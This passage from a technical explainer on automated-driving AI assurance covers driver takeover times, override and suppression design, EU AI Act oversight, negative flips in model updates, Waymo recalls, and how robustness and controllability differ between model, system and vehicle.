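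The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
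| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The result for sound comes from five or fewer studies, so it is less certain than the others. The first row shows that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time doesn't measure human ability alone. The group with the slowest average, almost 20 seconds, had a 60-second countdown. Most drivers in that study could presumably have taken over sooner, so the average doesn't mean that a car must always give drivers that long.

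Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and all of them date from 2018 or earlier, before drivers could get used to level 3 cars in everyday traffic. Participants in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, whereas a commuter may go for months without a request to take over, but may also know the car's warnings much better.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the analysis covered how fast drivers took over but not how well, and that averages hide much slower individuals. The second point matters because conditions with a slow average also tended to have a wide spread. For example, if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 370 takes longer than 10 seconds when the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. That rises to about one in 23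 when the mean is 4 seconds and the standard deviation is 3 seconds.

### What ten seconds allows

The average takeover time in the meta-analysis is well below the 10 seconds that a car must normally wait under the United Nations regulation before starting its minimum risk manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues discuss earlier reviews, one of which considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another found 10 seconds adequate. The limit therefore seems reasonable for most drivers, but the car must be able to handle situations where the driver does not take over in time.

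The driver can still take over after the ten seconds have passed, while the car is slowing down. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, so the driver is not guaranteed the full ten seconds.

The distance can be a bigger problem than the time. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper target for this manoeuvre, it stops after another 9 seconds and 163 metres, for a total of 19 seconds and 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the total is about 14 seconds and 201 metres.

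For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does not respond. An unplanned event may leave much less time. A car that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h will reach the obstruction in 5.5 seconds, which is too soon for many distracted drivers to take over. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself, even if the driver does not respond to the request.

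### Humans without attention, information or time

Critics of human control object that a person who is able to intervene may still be unable to help. A driver who is watching a film is not paying attention to the road. A driver who looks up at an alarm does not yet know what the traffic is doing or why the alarm went off, and near a blocked lane has too little time to respond. Better automation can make drivers less attentive. The United Nations recognises in its Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance that drivers may rely too much on more capable systems and supervise them less.

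Drivers may also be blamed for a handover that could never have worked. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also distinguishes showing that a car can drive from ensuring that ordinary people know how to operate it.

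The objection is convincing for emergencies. A safety case that relies on a distracted person to prevent a crash within two or three seconds is weak, even if the average driver in a simulator is fast enough. But the objection does not show that controllability is useless, because many handovers are predictable and the controller does not have to be human.

An automatic safe stop works even if the driver is asleep, but a car standing in a fast lane is itself a hazard. The United Nations regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes while stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

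Another option is a separate monitor that does not use AI. ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control. The control system can be a simple device, such as the battery monitor, which works continuously, whereas a driver's attention can lapse. However, a monitor that detects closed motorway lanes may need cameras and AI of its own, and could make the same mistakes as the system it monitors.

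Regulators have also begun to allow cars with no driver to fall back on. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules cover vehicles without a "fallback user". If there is such a user, the system must check that they are ready before handing over control, and stop safely if they are not. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers may therefore have to do more to justify their own handover times.

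Police officers must still be able to direct a driverless car. When they use hand signals, their control depends on the car's perception system, because the car cannot follow a signal it has not recognised. Waymo's recall over such signals therefore concerns controllability as well as robustness.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. They must also be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

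These duties match the two conditions in TS 8200, and ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Article 14 goes further on overseers' attention by requiring providers to enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no maximum takeover time or minimum share of successful interventions, so providers have to choose and justify these numbers.

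Article 14 applies to AI in many medical devices, for example, but not directly to cars. Under the Act, cars remain subject to vehicle approval law, but the European Commission must take requirements such as those in Article 14 into account when it adopts new rules under that law.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers therefore need to check the current consolidated text of the Act for their deadline.

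### When more power to intervene adds risk

A stop button or steering wheel that always works can also cause a crash. Suppose a driver falls asleep, wakes to an escalated warning and pulls the wheel to the left, where a lorry is overtaking. If the driver's input always has priority, the car hits the lorry, although the car would have been safe if the driver had not intervened.

The United Nations regulation limits the driver's power for this reason. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The force and duration needed to override the steering must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. The car may also reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. This last rule is an exception to the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the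 system "at any time".

The exception has its own danger because it relies on the car's perception. If the car detects a lorry that isn't there, it could stop the driver from steering away from a real obstacle. Suppose a fleet's automation makes ten errors that would each cause a crash, and drivers with full power to intervene prevent six of those crashes. The drivers also make 10,000 unnecessary inputs, ten of which cause crashes. Suppression prevents eight of these ten crashes but also blocks one of the six useful interventions.

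| | No driver override | Unrestricted override | Override with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes from automation errors | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes from driver inputs | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Here, unrestricted override is worse than no override, and suppression gives the best result. If only one unnecessary input in 20,000 caused a crash, unrestricted override would do better than suppression, with an average of 4.5 crashes compared with 5.1. A team deciding how much power a driver should have therefore needs to know how often drivers intervene wrongly and how often the car wrongly overrules them.

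## What makes an AI system updateable, and what happens to the safety evidence when it changes?

A driver who corrects a car's mistake may prevent one crash, but the car can make the same mistake again. To fix this, engineers have to change the system and then show that the changed version is safe. Updateability has six parts: finding a weakness while the system is in use, changing the data or the model, checking the change, approving it, delivering it and, if necessary, reversing it.

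### From a field finding to a new version

PAS 8800 covers updates in its clause on measures during operation. ISO starts with collecting field data, continues with evaluating the risk and choosing countermeasures, and ends with "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". For a stop-sign detector that misses snow-covered signs, these last four steps could be:

1. Retraining: the team collects and labels pictures of snowy signs, adds them to the training data and trains the network again.
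2. Revalidation: the team tests the new network on the old test images as well as the snowy ones, and then tests the complete AI system and the vehicle.
3. Reapproval: someone outside the team decides whether the revised assurance argument justifies a release. Some changes also need a regulator's approval.
4. Redeployment: the cars receive the new version, preferably in stages, so that engineers can stop if something goes wrong.

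The same clause calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. This can matter even if the software stays the same, because roads and traffic change.

Waymo's school-bus recall of 2025 involved every part of updateability except reversing an update. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

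Waymo later identified an event on 22 September as the first. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event.

### Why a small change can alter behaviour everywhere

The prediction change affected a feature that Waymo's engineers had not modified. Parts of a neural network depend on each other even more closely. A programmer can give an ordinary program a rule that runs only when there is snow. But a typical network processes every input with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so engineers cannot change only its response to snowy signs. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists this "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verification and validation.

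A detector with only two weights shows the effect. It measures redness (r) and the clarity of an eight-sided outline (e), both from 0 to 1, and reports a stop sign if the score is at least 2. To catch faded signs, the engineers raise the weight on the outline from 1 to 1.5.

| Object | r | e | Old score (2r + e) | New score (2r + 1.5e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.70, detected | 3.15, detected |
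| Faded stop sign | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.70, missed | 2.15, detected |
| Brown eight-sided shop sign | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.60, ignored | 2.10, false detection |

The change fixes the error on the faded sign but creates one on the shop sign, which nobody was thinking about. Real networks have millions of weights, and retraining can change all of them.

After an update, a team can usually reuse its hazard analysis, test scenarios and labelled images, but the measured miss rates and proofs of local robustness apply only to the old weights. Repeating Kaulen's 10,000 proof attempts for one new network could take up to 116 days if the tool handled one image at a time. Thresholds on confidence scores also need rechecking, because a score of 0.80 from the new network may correspond to a different chance of error.

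### Negative flips and forgetting

The shop sign is an example of a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how common such cases are in image classification. They define the negative flip rate as:

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all test cases)

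Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random initial weights each classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences are negative flips, meaning images that go from right to wrong, replacing one network with the other produces a negative flip rate (NFR) of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Negative flips occur even when the new network is much more accurate. Replacing the much older AlexNet with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the total number of errors, but about 3% of the images still flipped from right to wrong.

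This happens because training minimises the average error, and many different sets of weights reach about the same average while failing on different images. Yan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on training images that the old model had classified correctly. They call this focal distillation. They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. In this experiment, the old and new models had the same design:

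| Method | Old error rate | New error rate | NFR | Parameters in new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The ensembles produced even fewer negative flips, but they need about 16 times as many parameters, which is a serious drawback for a processor in a car. Even at the ensembles' rate, there would be 17,000 negative flips in a million cases.

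Simpler methods were unreliable. When Yan and colleagues only gave more weight to images that the old model had classified correctly, the NFR fell to 5.72% on ImageNet but rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips from accuracy to robustness. The old and new networks could each withstand attacks on 60% of the test images, but on a different 60%. A team that compared only the totals would not notice that the update had made some stop signs easier to attack. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method intended to reduce flips by preserving margins, meaning the correct class's lead over other classes.

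Forgetting is a related problem, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning from new data. If engineers continued training the stop-sign detector only on snowy pictures, it could get worse at recognising signs in dry weather. They can reduce this risk by mixing old pictures with the new ones. But a network can keep its average performance on dry roads and still have negative flips there, so a test for forgetting that measures only the average will miss them.

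### A better detector with 15,000 new errors

Suppose an update raises a sign classifier's accuracy from 95% to 96%, and 1.5% of all cases flip from right to wrong. For a million decisions, the results are:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 935,000 | 15,000 | 950,000 |
| Old model wrong | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 960,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

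The update corrects 25,000 errors and introduces 15,000, so more than a third of the new model's errors are ones that the old model did not make. If the two models' errors were independent, the NFR would be 95% × 4% = 3.8%. The example's NFR of 1.5% is 39% of that, which is realistic, since Yan and colleagues measured a ratio of 30% with ordinary training.

Whether the update makes the car safer depends on which cases flip. Suppose 100,000 of the decisions are safety-critical because they involve stop signs and other signs that a car must not miss. If 6,000 of the new errors and 4,000 of the corrections are in this group, critical errors rise by 2,000, even though total errors fall by 10,000. The first useful indicator is therefore the flip rate on safety-critical cases, which here is 6,000 in 100,000, or 6%. A team can measure it by running both versions on the same labelled images, and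 can then examine each flip to see what went wrong.

A second indicator is the time between finding a problem in the field and deploying a fix. If the fleet makes a million such decisions a day and nobody notices the problem before release, the update causes 2,000 additional critical errors a day. If the fix takes 56 days, as in the school-bus case, 112,000 of these errors would occur in that time.

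The third indicator is rollback time, the time needed to restore the previous version on every affected car. A rollback within two days of the finding would limit the additional critical errors to about 4,000. It would also bring back 12,000 less serious errors a day, so the team must decide in advance which kinds of error justify a rollback.

### Delivering an update without having a remedy

Waymo can deliver software to its fleet quickly. Its school-bus fix reached all the affected cars in 12 days, and its construction-zone update of June 2026 took 13 days, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. But the complete process, from the first known events, took 56 days for the first and 79 days for the second. Most of that time went into recognising the problem, finding its cause, and developing and testing a change.

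Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy when Rivers reported on it on 30 November.

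The company could send updates to the same cars in both cases, but it had a tested solution for only one. For closed lanes, it stopped driving on freeways as an interim measure. Its response to an earlier recall over flooded roads was similar. According to NHTSA's letter to the company, all affected cars had new maps and stricter weather limits by 20 April 2026, while the remedy was still under development.

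An interim restriction of this kind changes the ODD but leaves the car's ability to handle the hazard unchanged. Because the driving software can stay the same, the existing safety evidence for the remaining roads is more likely to hold. The team still has to check whether the restriction sends the cars onto other roads more often and so changes their overall risk.

Installing a fix on every car may not solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, and most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo completed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that it is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. The later incidents may have a different cause from the one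 Waymo fixed. Even so, a team that stops timing at 56 days would record a quick repair, so it should also count how often the same kind of event happens afterwards.

A rollback would have helped in only some of these cases. The school-bus behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so restoring the previous version could have removed it, though this might also have undone other improvements. The construction-zone recall covered software dating back to March 2022, so Waymo had no obvious earlier version to return to.

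### How rules handle updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) is the main international rule on vehicle software updates and the systems that manufacturers use to manage them. Manufacturers must record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether it affects any requirement under which an authority approved the vehicle type. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that they must also confirm that they have adequately verified and validated the update. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version.

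An updated neural network that makes 15,000 new errors per million decisions can still install correctly, so this protection against failed updates would not catch the errors. Whether they are caught depends on what the manufacturer and the approval authority accept as adequate validation. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to the regulation. That standard covers software update engineering for road vehicles in general, so a team still needs AI-specific tests, such as those for negative flips.

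The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

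This approach suits changes such as retraining a scan-reading system on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to keep its accuracy on old scanners and to miss no more than 0.2% of the dangerous findings that the old version detected. The manufacturer would have to choose that limit before seeing the results, which makes it harder to excuse a bad update. The plan is less useful for weaknesses that nobody foresaw, which are often the ones engineers most need to fix.

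The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also qualify. The provider must have a substantially modified system assessed again. The 1.5% flip rate alone is not enough to determine whether the retraining is a substantial modification. The provider must also determine whether the original assessment planned for the retraining and whether the new errors affect required properties such as accuracy and robustness.

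Of the three approaches, the FDA's is the most useful model for safety evidence because it makes the manufacturer commit to its test methods before the change. The UN regulation is stronger on delivery because it covers records and failed installations. A carmaker could combine them by adding a limit on critical flips to the validation it already has to document.

### Fast repair and stable evidence

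Engineers have reason to repair a known fault quickly, because it keeps endangering people until they do. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school-bus behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. But an update had caused this behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about updating quickly. Frequent updates also leave little time to gather evidence about any one version. If a fleet drives ten million kilometres a month and receives a new network every month, it never drives more than ten million kilometres with the same network.

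Suppose a known fault causes one incident a day. If engineers release a fix immediately, it has a 20% chance of introducing a new fault that will cause 100 incidents. Another week of testing reduces this chance to 5%.

| | Known fault causes 1 incident a day | Known fault causes 3 incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 expected incidents | 20 expected incidents |
| Test for another week | 7 + 5 = 12 | 21 + 5 = 26 |
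| Restrict operation and test | 5 | 5 |

Waiting is better for the less frequent fault, and immediate release is better for the more frequent one. Restricting operation is the safest choice in both cases if it completely avoids the known fault. A robotaxi company can do this by taking its cars off freeways. Restriction is harder for a hospital that relies on a device every day, because patients may be worse off without it. The comparison also gives every incident equal weight, but a fault that could kill someone may justify a restriction after a single event.

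Delivering an update in stages means a serious new fault affects fewer cars before engineers notice it. This works well for common faults, but a rare one may not appear until every car has the update.

### Continual learning

Updates are hardest to justify when a system keeps learning during use. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. If each car in a fleet of 4,488 learned separately, every car would soon have a different network, and testing one would not be enough to establish the safety of the others.

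Small changes can also add up. Suppose a network updates itself every night and an automatic check rejects any update with a flip rate above 0.2%. If each update flips 0.1% of cases from right to wrong, every update passes. But after 30 nights, the network may get up to 3% of cases wrong that the original got right. The check should compare each new version with the last fully validated one as well as with the previous night's. A rollback should return to the validated version, since the previous night's may already contain most of the errors.

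The simplest solution is to keep the weights fixed while the cars are in use. The cars collect data, engineers train a new network centrally, and every car receives the same tested version. This turns continual learning into a series of ordinary updates, but the system can no longer adapt immediately to an individual vehicle or patient.

That loss matters for a function such as the battery estimator, because batteries age differently. Engineers could leave the network fixed and let each car adjust a single correction factor for its battery's capacity, for example between 0.7 and 1.0. They could test the estimator across that whole range before release. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. If all of a network's weights can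 change, however, engineers cannot test every combination in advance, so they have to limit what the network's output can do, as the battery's simple monitor does.

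## How does the meaning of a property change between model, system and vehicle?

The monitor in the battery study makes the estimator as a whole safer, but leaves its neural network unchanged. An engineer could correctly call the whole estimator robust and its network fragile. A claim about a property is therefore incomplete until it names the thing that has the property. "The stop-sign detector is robust" could refer to the trained model, to the AI system with its tracking software or, loosely, to the car that stops at the sign.

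Which standard applies also depends on whether the property belongs to the model, the system or the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that a pre-processing step without AI falls under ISO 26262 even if it is part of an AI system. For example, if an ordinary program brightens the detector's images before they reach the network, a robustness claim about the AI system needs evidence under both ISO 26262 and PAS 8800.

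### Three properties and five bearers

Each cell gives a meaning and then a possible indicator:

| | Dataset | Model | AI system | Vehicle | Operating organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does not apply; coverage of difficult conditions matters instead. *Share of listed conditions with enough images* | Answers stay correct when inputs change. *Drop in accuracy in fog* | Output stays correct and available. *Wrong and missing answers per 1,000 images in fog* | The car stays safe when conditions change. *Hazardous events per million km in fog* | The fleet stays safe when conditions change unexpectedly. *Hours from first report to restriction* |
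| Controllability | Does not apply | Does not apply to a fixed trained function; people intervene through the system around it | A person or other agent can intervene. *Share of stop commands that take effect within 100 ms* | People can avoid harm once a hazard occurs (ISO 26262). *Class C0 to C3 for each hazard* | Staff can restrict or stop the fleet. *Time until every affected car has stopped* |
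| Updateability | The team can correct data and recover old versions. *Share of images with a recorded source and version* | Retraining fixes a weakness without adding serious errors. *Flip rate on safety-critical cases* | The new model works with the existing software. *Share of integration tests passed* | The car installs an update or restores the old version. *Share of cars that do so correctly* | Staff find, fix and approve. *Days from first event to working remedy* |

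A dataset can't be robust or controllable because it does nothing by itself. For datasets, the TAID Working Group instead lists completeness, which is how fully the data cover the operational design domain (ODD), and a separate property for how closely their distribution matches real inputs. A dataset with 500 images for every type of weather may be complete, but it contains far too much fog to represent a region with ten foggy days a year. A model's average accuracy on that dataset would be a poor estimate of its average accuracy in the region.

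Some abilities belong to the organisation because no car has them on its own. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft on statistical methods, requires regularly collecting representative data during operation and retesting against the original thresholds. Someone has to collect those data, label them where necessary and act on the results. Similarly, Waymo delivered its school-bus fix in 12 days, which mostly reflects how updateable its cars are, but the complete repair took 56 days, which mostly reflects how updateable the whole operation is.

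### Two meanings of controllability

In ISO 26262, controllability is the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition to a system that keeps a car in its lane. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* stresses that controllability means control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics. The persons involved can also include passengers and people nearby, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

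Engineers rate controllability during the concept phase, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers in Part 3. They combine it with severity and exposure to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous development must be. For a hazard with the highest severity (S3) and the highest exposure (E4), the results are:

| Class | Meaning | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
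| C0 | Controllable in general | None required |
| C1 | Simply controllable | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | D (the strictest) |

The numbers run in the opposite direction from what the name suggests, so a hazard with a high controllability class is hard to control.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as a property of the AI system, meaning that a person or other agent can intervene in it. The ISO 26262 controllability rating can change even if this property stays the same. Brewer and colleagues analysed level 2 lane centring with an attentive driver and again with an inattentive one. The AI system and its off switch were the same, but an inattentive driver may not be able to take over immediately, which can raise the ASIL. For levels 4 and 5, which do not rely on a driver, they always chose C3 because the car may have no steering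 wheel or pedals. A remote operator might still be able to stop that car at any time, which would make its AI system highly controllable in the ISO/IEC sense.

Confusing the two meanings can produce a dangerous requirement. Suppose a lane-centring system could steer the car out of its lane on a motorway. The vehicle's engineers rate this hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. A colleague who knows only the AI definition takes C3 for a weakness of the AI system and writes, "The AI system shall achieve controllability class C1." The AI team adds an off switch and shows that it releases the steering within 100 ms in 999 of 1,000 trials. The colleague then changes the rating to C1, which lowers the ASIL from D to B.

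The switch works, but the hazard is as hard to control as before. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. If it drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it crosses the line after 0.8 seconds, but drivers in the meta-analysis of takeover times needed 2.7 seconds on average. The lower ASIL adds to the danger because it allows less rigorous development of the steering function.

The engineers should keep the hazard at C3 and write separate requirements for the AI system. One could require the system to detect and stop a wrong steering command within 0.3 seconds without the driver's help. Another could require it to release the steering within 100 ms of a driver's request.

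The two meanings are still connected. In a separate analysis of lane centring, NHTSA lists failure to disengage on request under one of its vehicle-level hazards. It also describes limiting the system's steering torque, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. With such a limit, the driver can intervene more easily and has a better chance of avoiding harm, but the system may be restricted to gentler curves.

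NHTSA's analysts defined the hazard of excessive steering without assuming a torque limit, and they considered safety strategies only after the hazard analysis. This order prevents circular reasoning, because counting the limit when rating the hazard could lower the ASIL that engineers must follow when they build the limit.

Since safety definitions take priority in PAS 8800, a team could reserve "controllability" for the ISO 26262 rating and call the AI system's property "ability to intervene".

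### A monitor in fog

Robustness keeps the same general meaning for a model and an AI system, but the results can still differ. Suppose a model classifies road signs with 98% accuracy in clear weather and 80% in fog. A monitor rejects 2% of clear images and 90% of foggy ones, whether or not the model is right. For 10,000 images in each condition, with one sign in each image, the results are:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
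|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 9,604 | 800 |
| Accepted, wrong | 196 | 200 |
| Rejected, no answer | 200 | 9,000 |

The model is not robust to fog, which lowers its accuracy by 18 percentage points. But the AI system gives a wrong answer for about 2% of all images with or without fog, so it looks robust if the team measures only accepted errors per image.

Two other indicators reveal the problem. The system answers only 10% of the time in fog, compared with 98% in clear weather. When it does answer in fog, it is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as the model alone. A monitor whose rejections are unrelated to the model's errors reduces the number of answers without making them more reliable.

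The monitor's effect on the vehicle depends on what the car does when it receives no answer. If its planner assumes there is no sign, the car lacks the correct information for 9,200 of the 10,000 foggy images, compared with 2,000 without the monitor. If the car instead slows down and starts a handover when the answers stop, the monitor could make it much safer.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that rejection and error are independent. In general:

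accepted errors = P(model is wrong) × P(monitor accepts, given that the model is wrong)

Three monitors could each reject 9,000 of the 10,000 foggy images and have very different results:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets errors | 1,980 of 2,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Independent of errors | 1,800 of 2,000 | 200 | 20% |
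| Tends to miss errors | 1,400 of 2,000 | 600 | 60% |

The 90% rejection rate is therefore not enough to determine how much the monitor helps. A team also needs to measure how often the monitor rejects images that the model gets wrong. A monitor that relies on the model's confidence may miss errors if fog makes the model confidently wrong. This happened in the CARLA test when a detector labelled pedestrians as statues. The example also treats every image separately, although errors and rejections in real fog can persist from one video frame to the next.

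*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* adds that when a system relies on a monitor, the AI component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of that component. In the fog example, the model would still need its own robustness requirement for errors that the monitor accepts.

### Robust parts in a fragile system

Conversely, the complete system can fail even when every part meets its requirement. Suppose the car with 0.8 m of space on each side has three components. In heavy rain, its lane detector locates the centre of the lane to within 0.3 m, its planner keeps the planned path within 0.3 m of that centre, and its steering follows the path to within 0.3 m. Each component passes its own test, but if all three errors are in the same direction, they can add up to 0.9 m, which puts the car 0.1 m over the line.

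If the errors were independent, they would rarely all be large and in the same direction. But rain can hide lane markings and reduce the tyres' grip at the same time, so engineers can't assume independence without evidence.

Brewer and colleagues describe a similar problem with electronic faults. A system is fail-operational if it keeps its essential functions after a first fault. A lane-centring system could achieve this with three controllers, so that two can outvote a faulty third. But if their commands reach the wheels only through one electric steering motor, a fault in that motor can disable the whole function. The steering must also be fail-operational, or the car needs another way to turn, such as braking the wheels on one side.

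A system's properties therefore cannot be determined simply by combining those of its components. A system can be safer in fog than its model, or less robust than any of its components. A safety case needs evidence for each component, system or vehicle that its claims mention, and an argument that connects this evidence. The argument has to cover common causes of failure, such as rain, and how each component responds when another gives a wrong answer or none.

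### Component scores and driving outcomes

Simulations can show how well component scores predict driving performance. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) installed 16 laser-based detectors, one at a time, in the same simulated car. They compared the number of collisions with each detector's average precision and its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also reflects errors in position, size, direction and speed.

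In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier work. They also tested a safety-oriented version of NDS that favours predictions that cover the whole object and do not place it farther away than it is. A detector that places a lorry 2 m too far away may cause a crash, whereas placing it 2 m too close may cause unnecessary braking.

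In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined published results for planners, which choose the car's path. Open-loop tests score a planned path against a recording. In closed-loop tests, the simulated car follows its plan and other road users react. The closed-loop "driving score" combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

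Correlations range from 0 (no linear or ranking relationship, depending on the method) to 1 (a perfect one), ignoring the sign:

| Component score | Outcome in simulated driving | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Collisions | 0.90 | Schreier and colleagues |
| NDS | Collisions | 0.91 | Schreier and colleagues |
| Average precision | Collision rate | 0.70 | Liao and colleagues |
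| NDS | Collision rate | 0.81 | Liao and colleagues |
| Safety-oriented NDS | Collision rate | 0.93 | Liao and colleagues |
| Distance from reference path | Driving score | 0.36 | Wang and colleagues |
| Open-loop collision score | Driving score | 0.45 | Wang and colleagues |
| Combined open-loop score | Driving score | 0.90 | Wang and colleagues |

Component scores are useful for comparing designs. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate them, compared with three days to test one detector in the simulated car. But all their detectors worked with the same planner, and another planner might react differently to the same errors. Half of the detectors were also only half trained, which probably widened the range of quality and made a strong correlation easier to find. Even a correlation of 0.9 shows only that better scores tend to go with fewer collisions, not how many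 collisions correspond to a given score.

Of the eight planners, SafeDrive had the best open-loop safety scores but ranked fifth when driving, with a driving score of 66.8 against 89.2 for the leader. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that their scoring rules for this comparison count slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain. Because the driving score rewards progress as well as safety, a low score does not prove that a planner crashes more.

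A low collision rate in a test can also be misleading. A practitioner quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) warned that a system may achieve a low rate by braking hard so often that other cars rear-end it.

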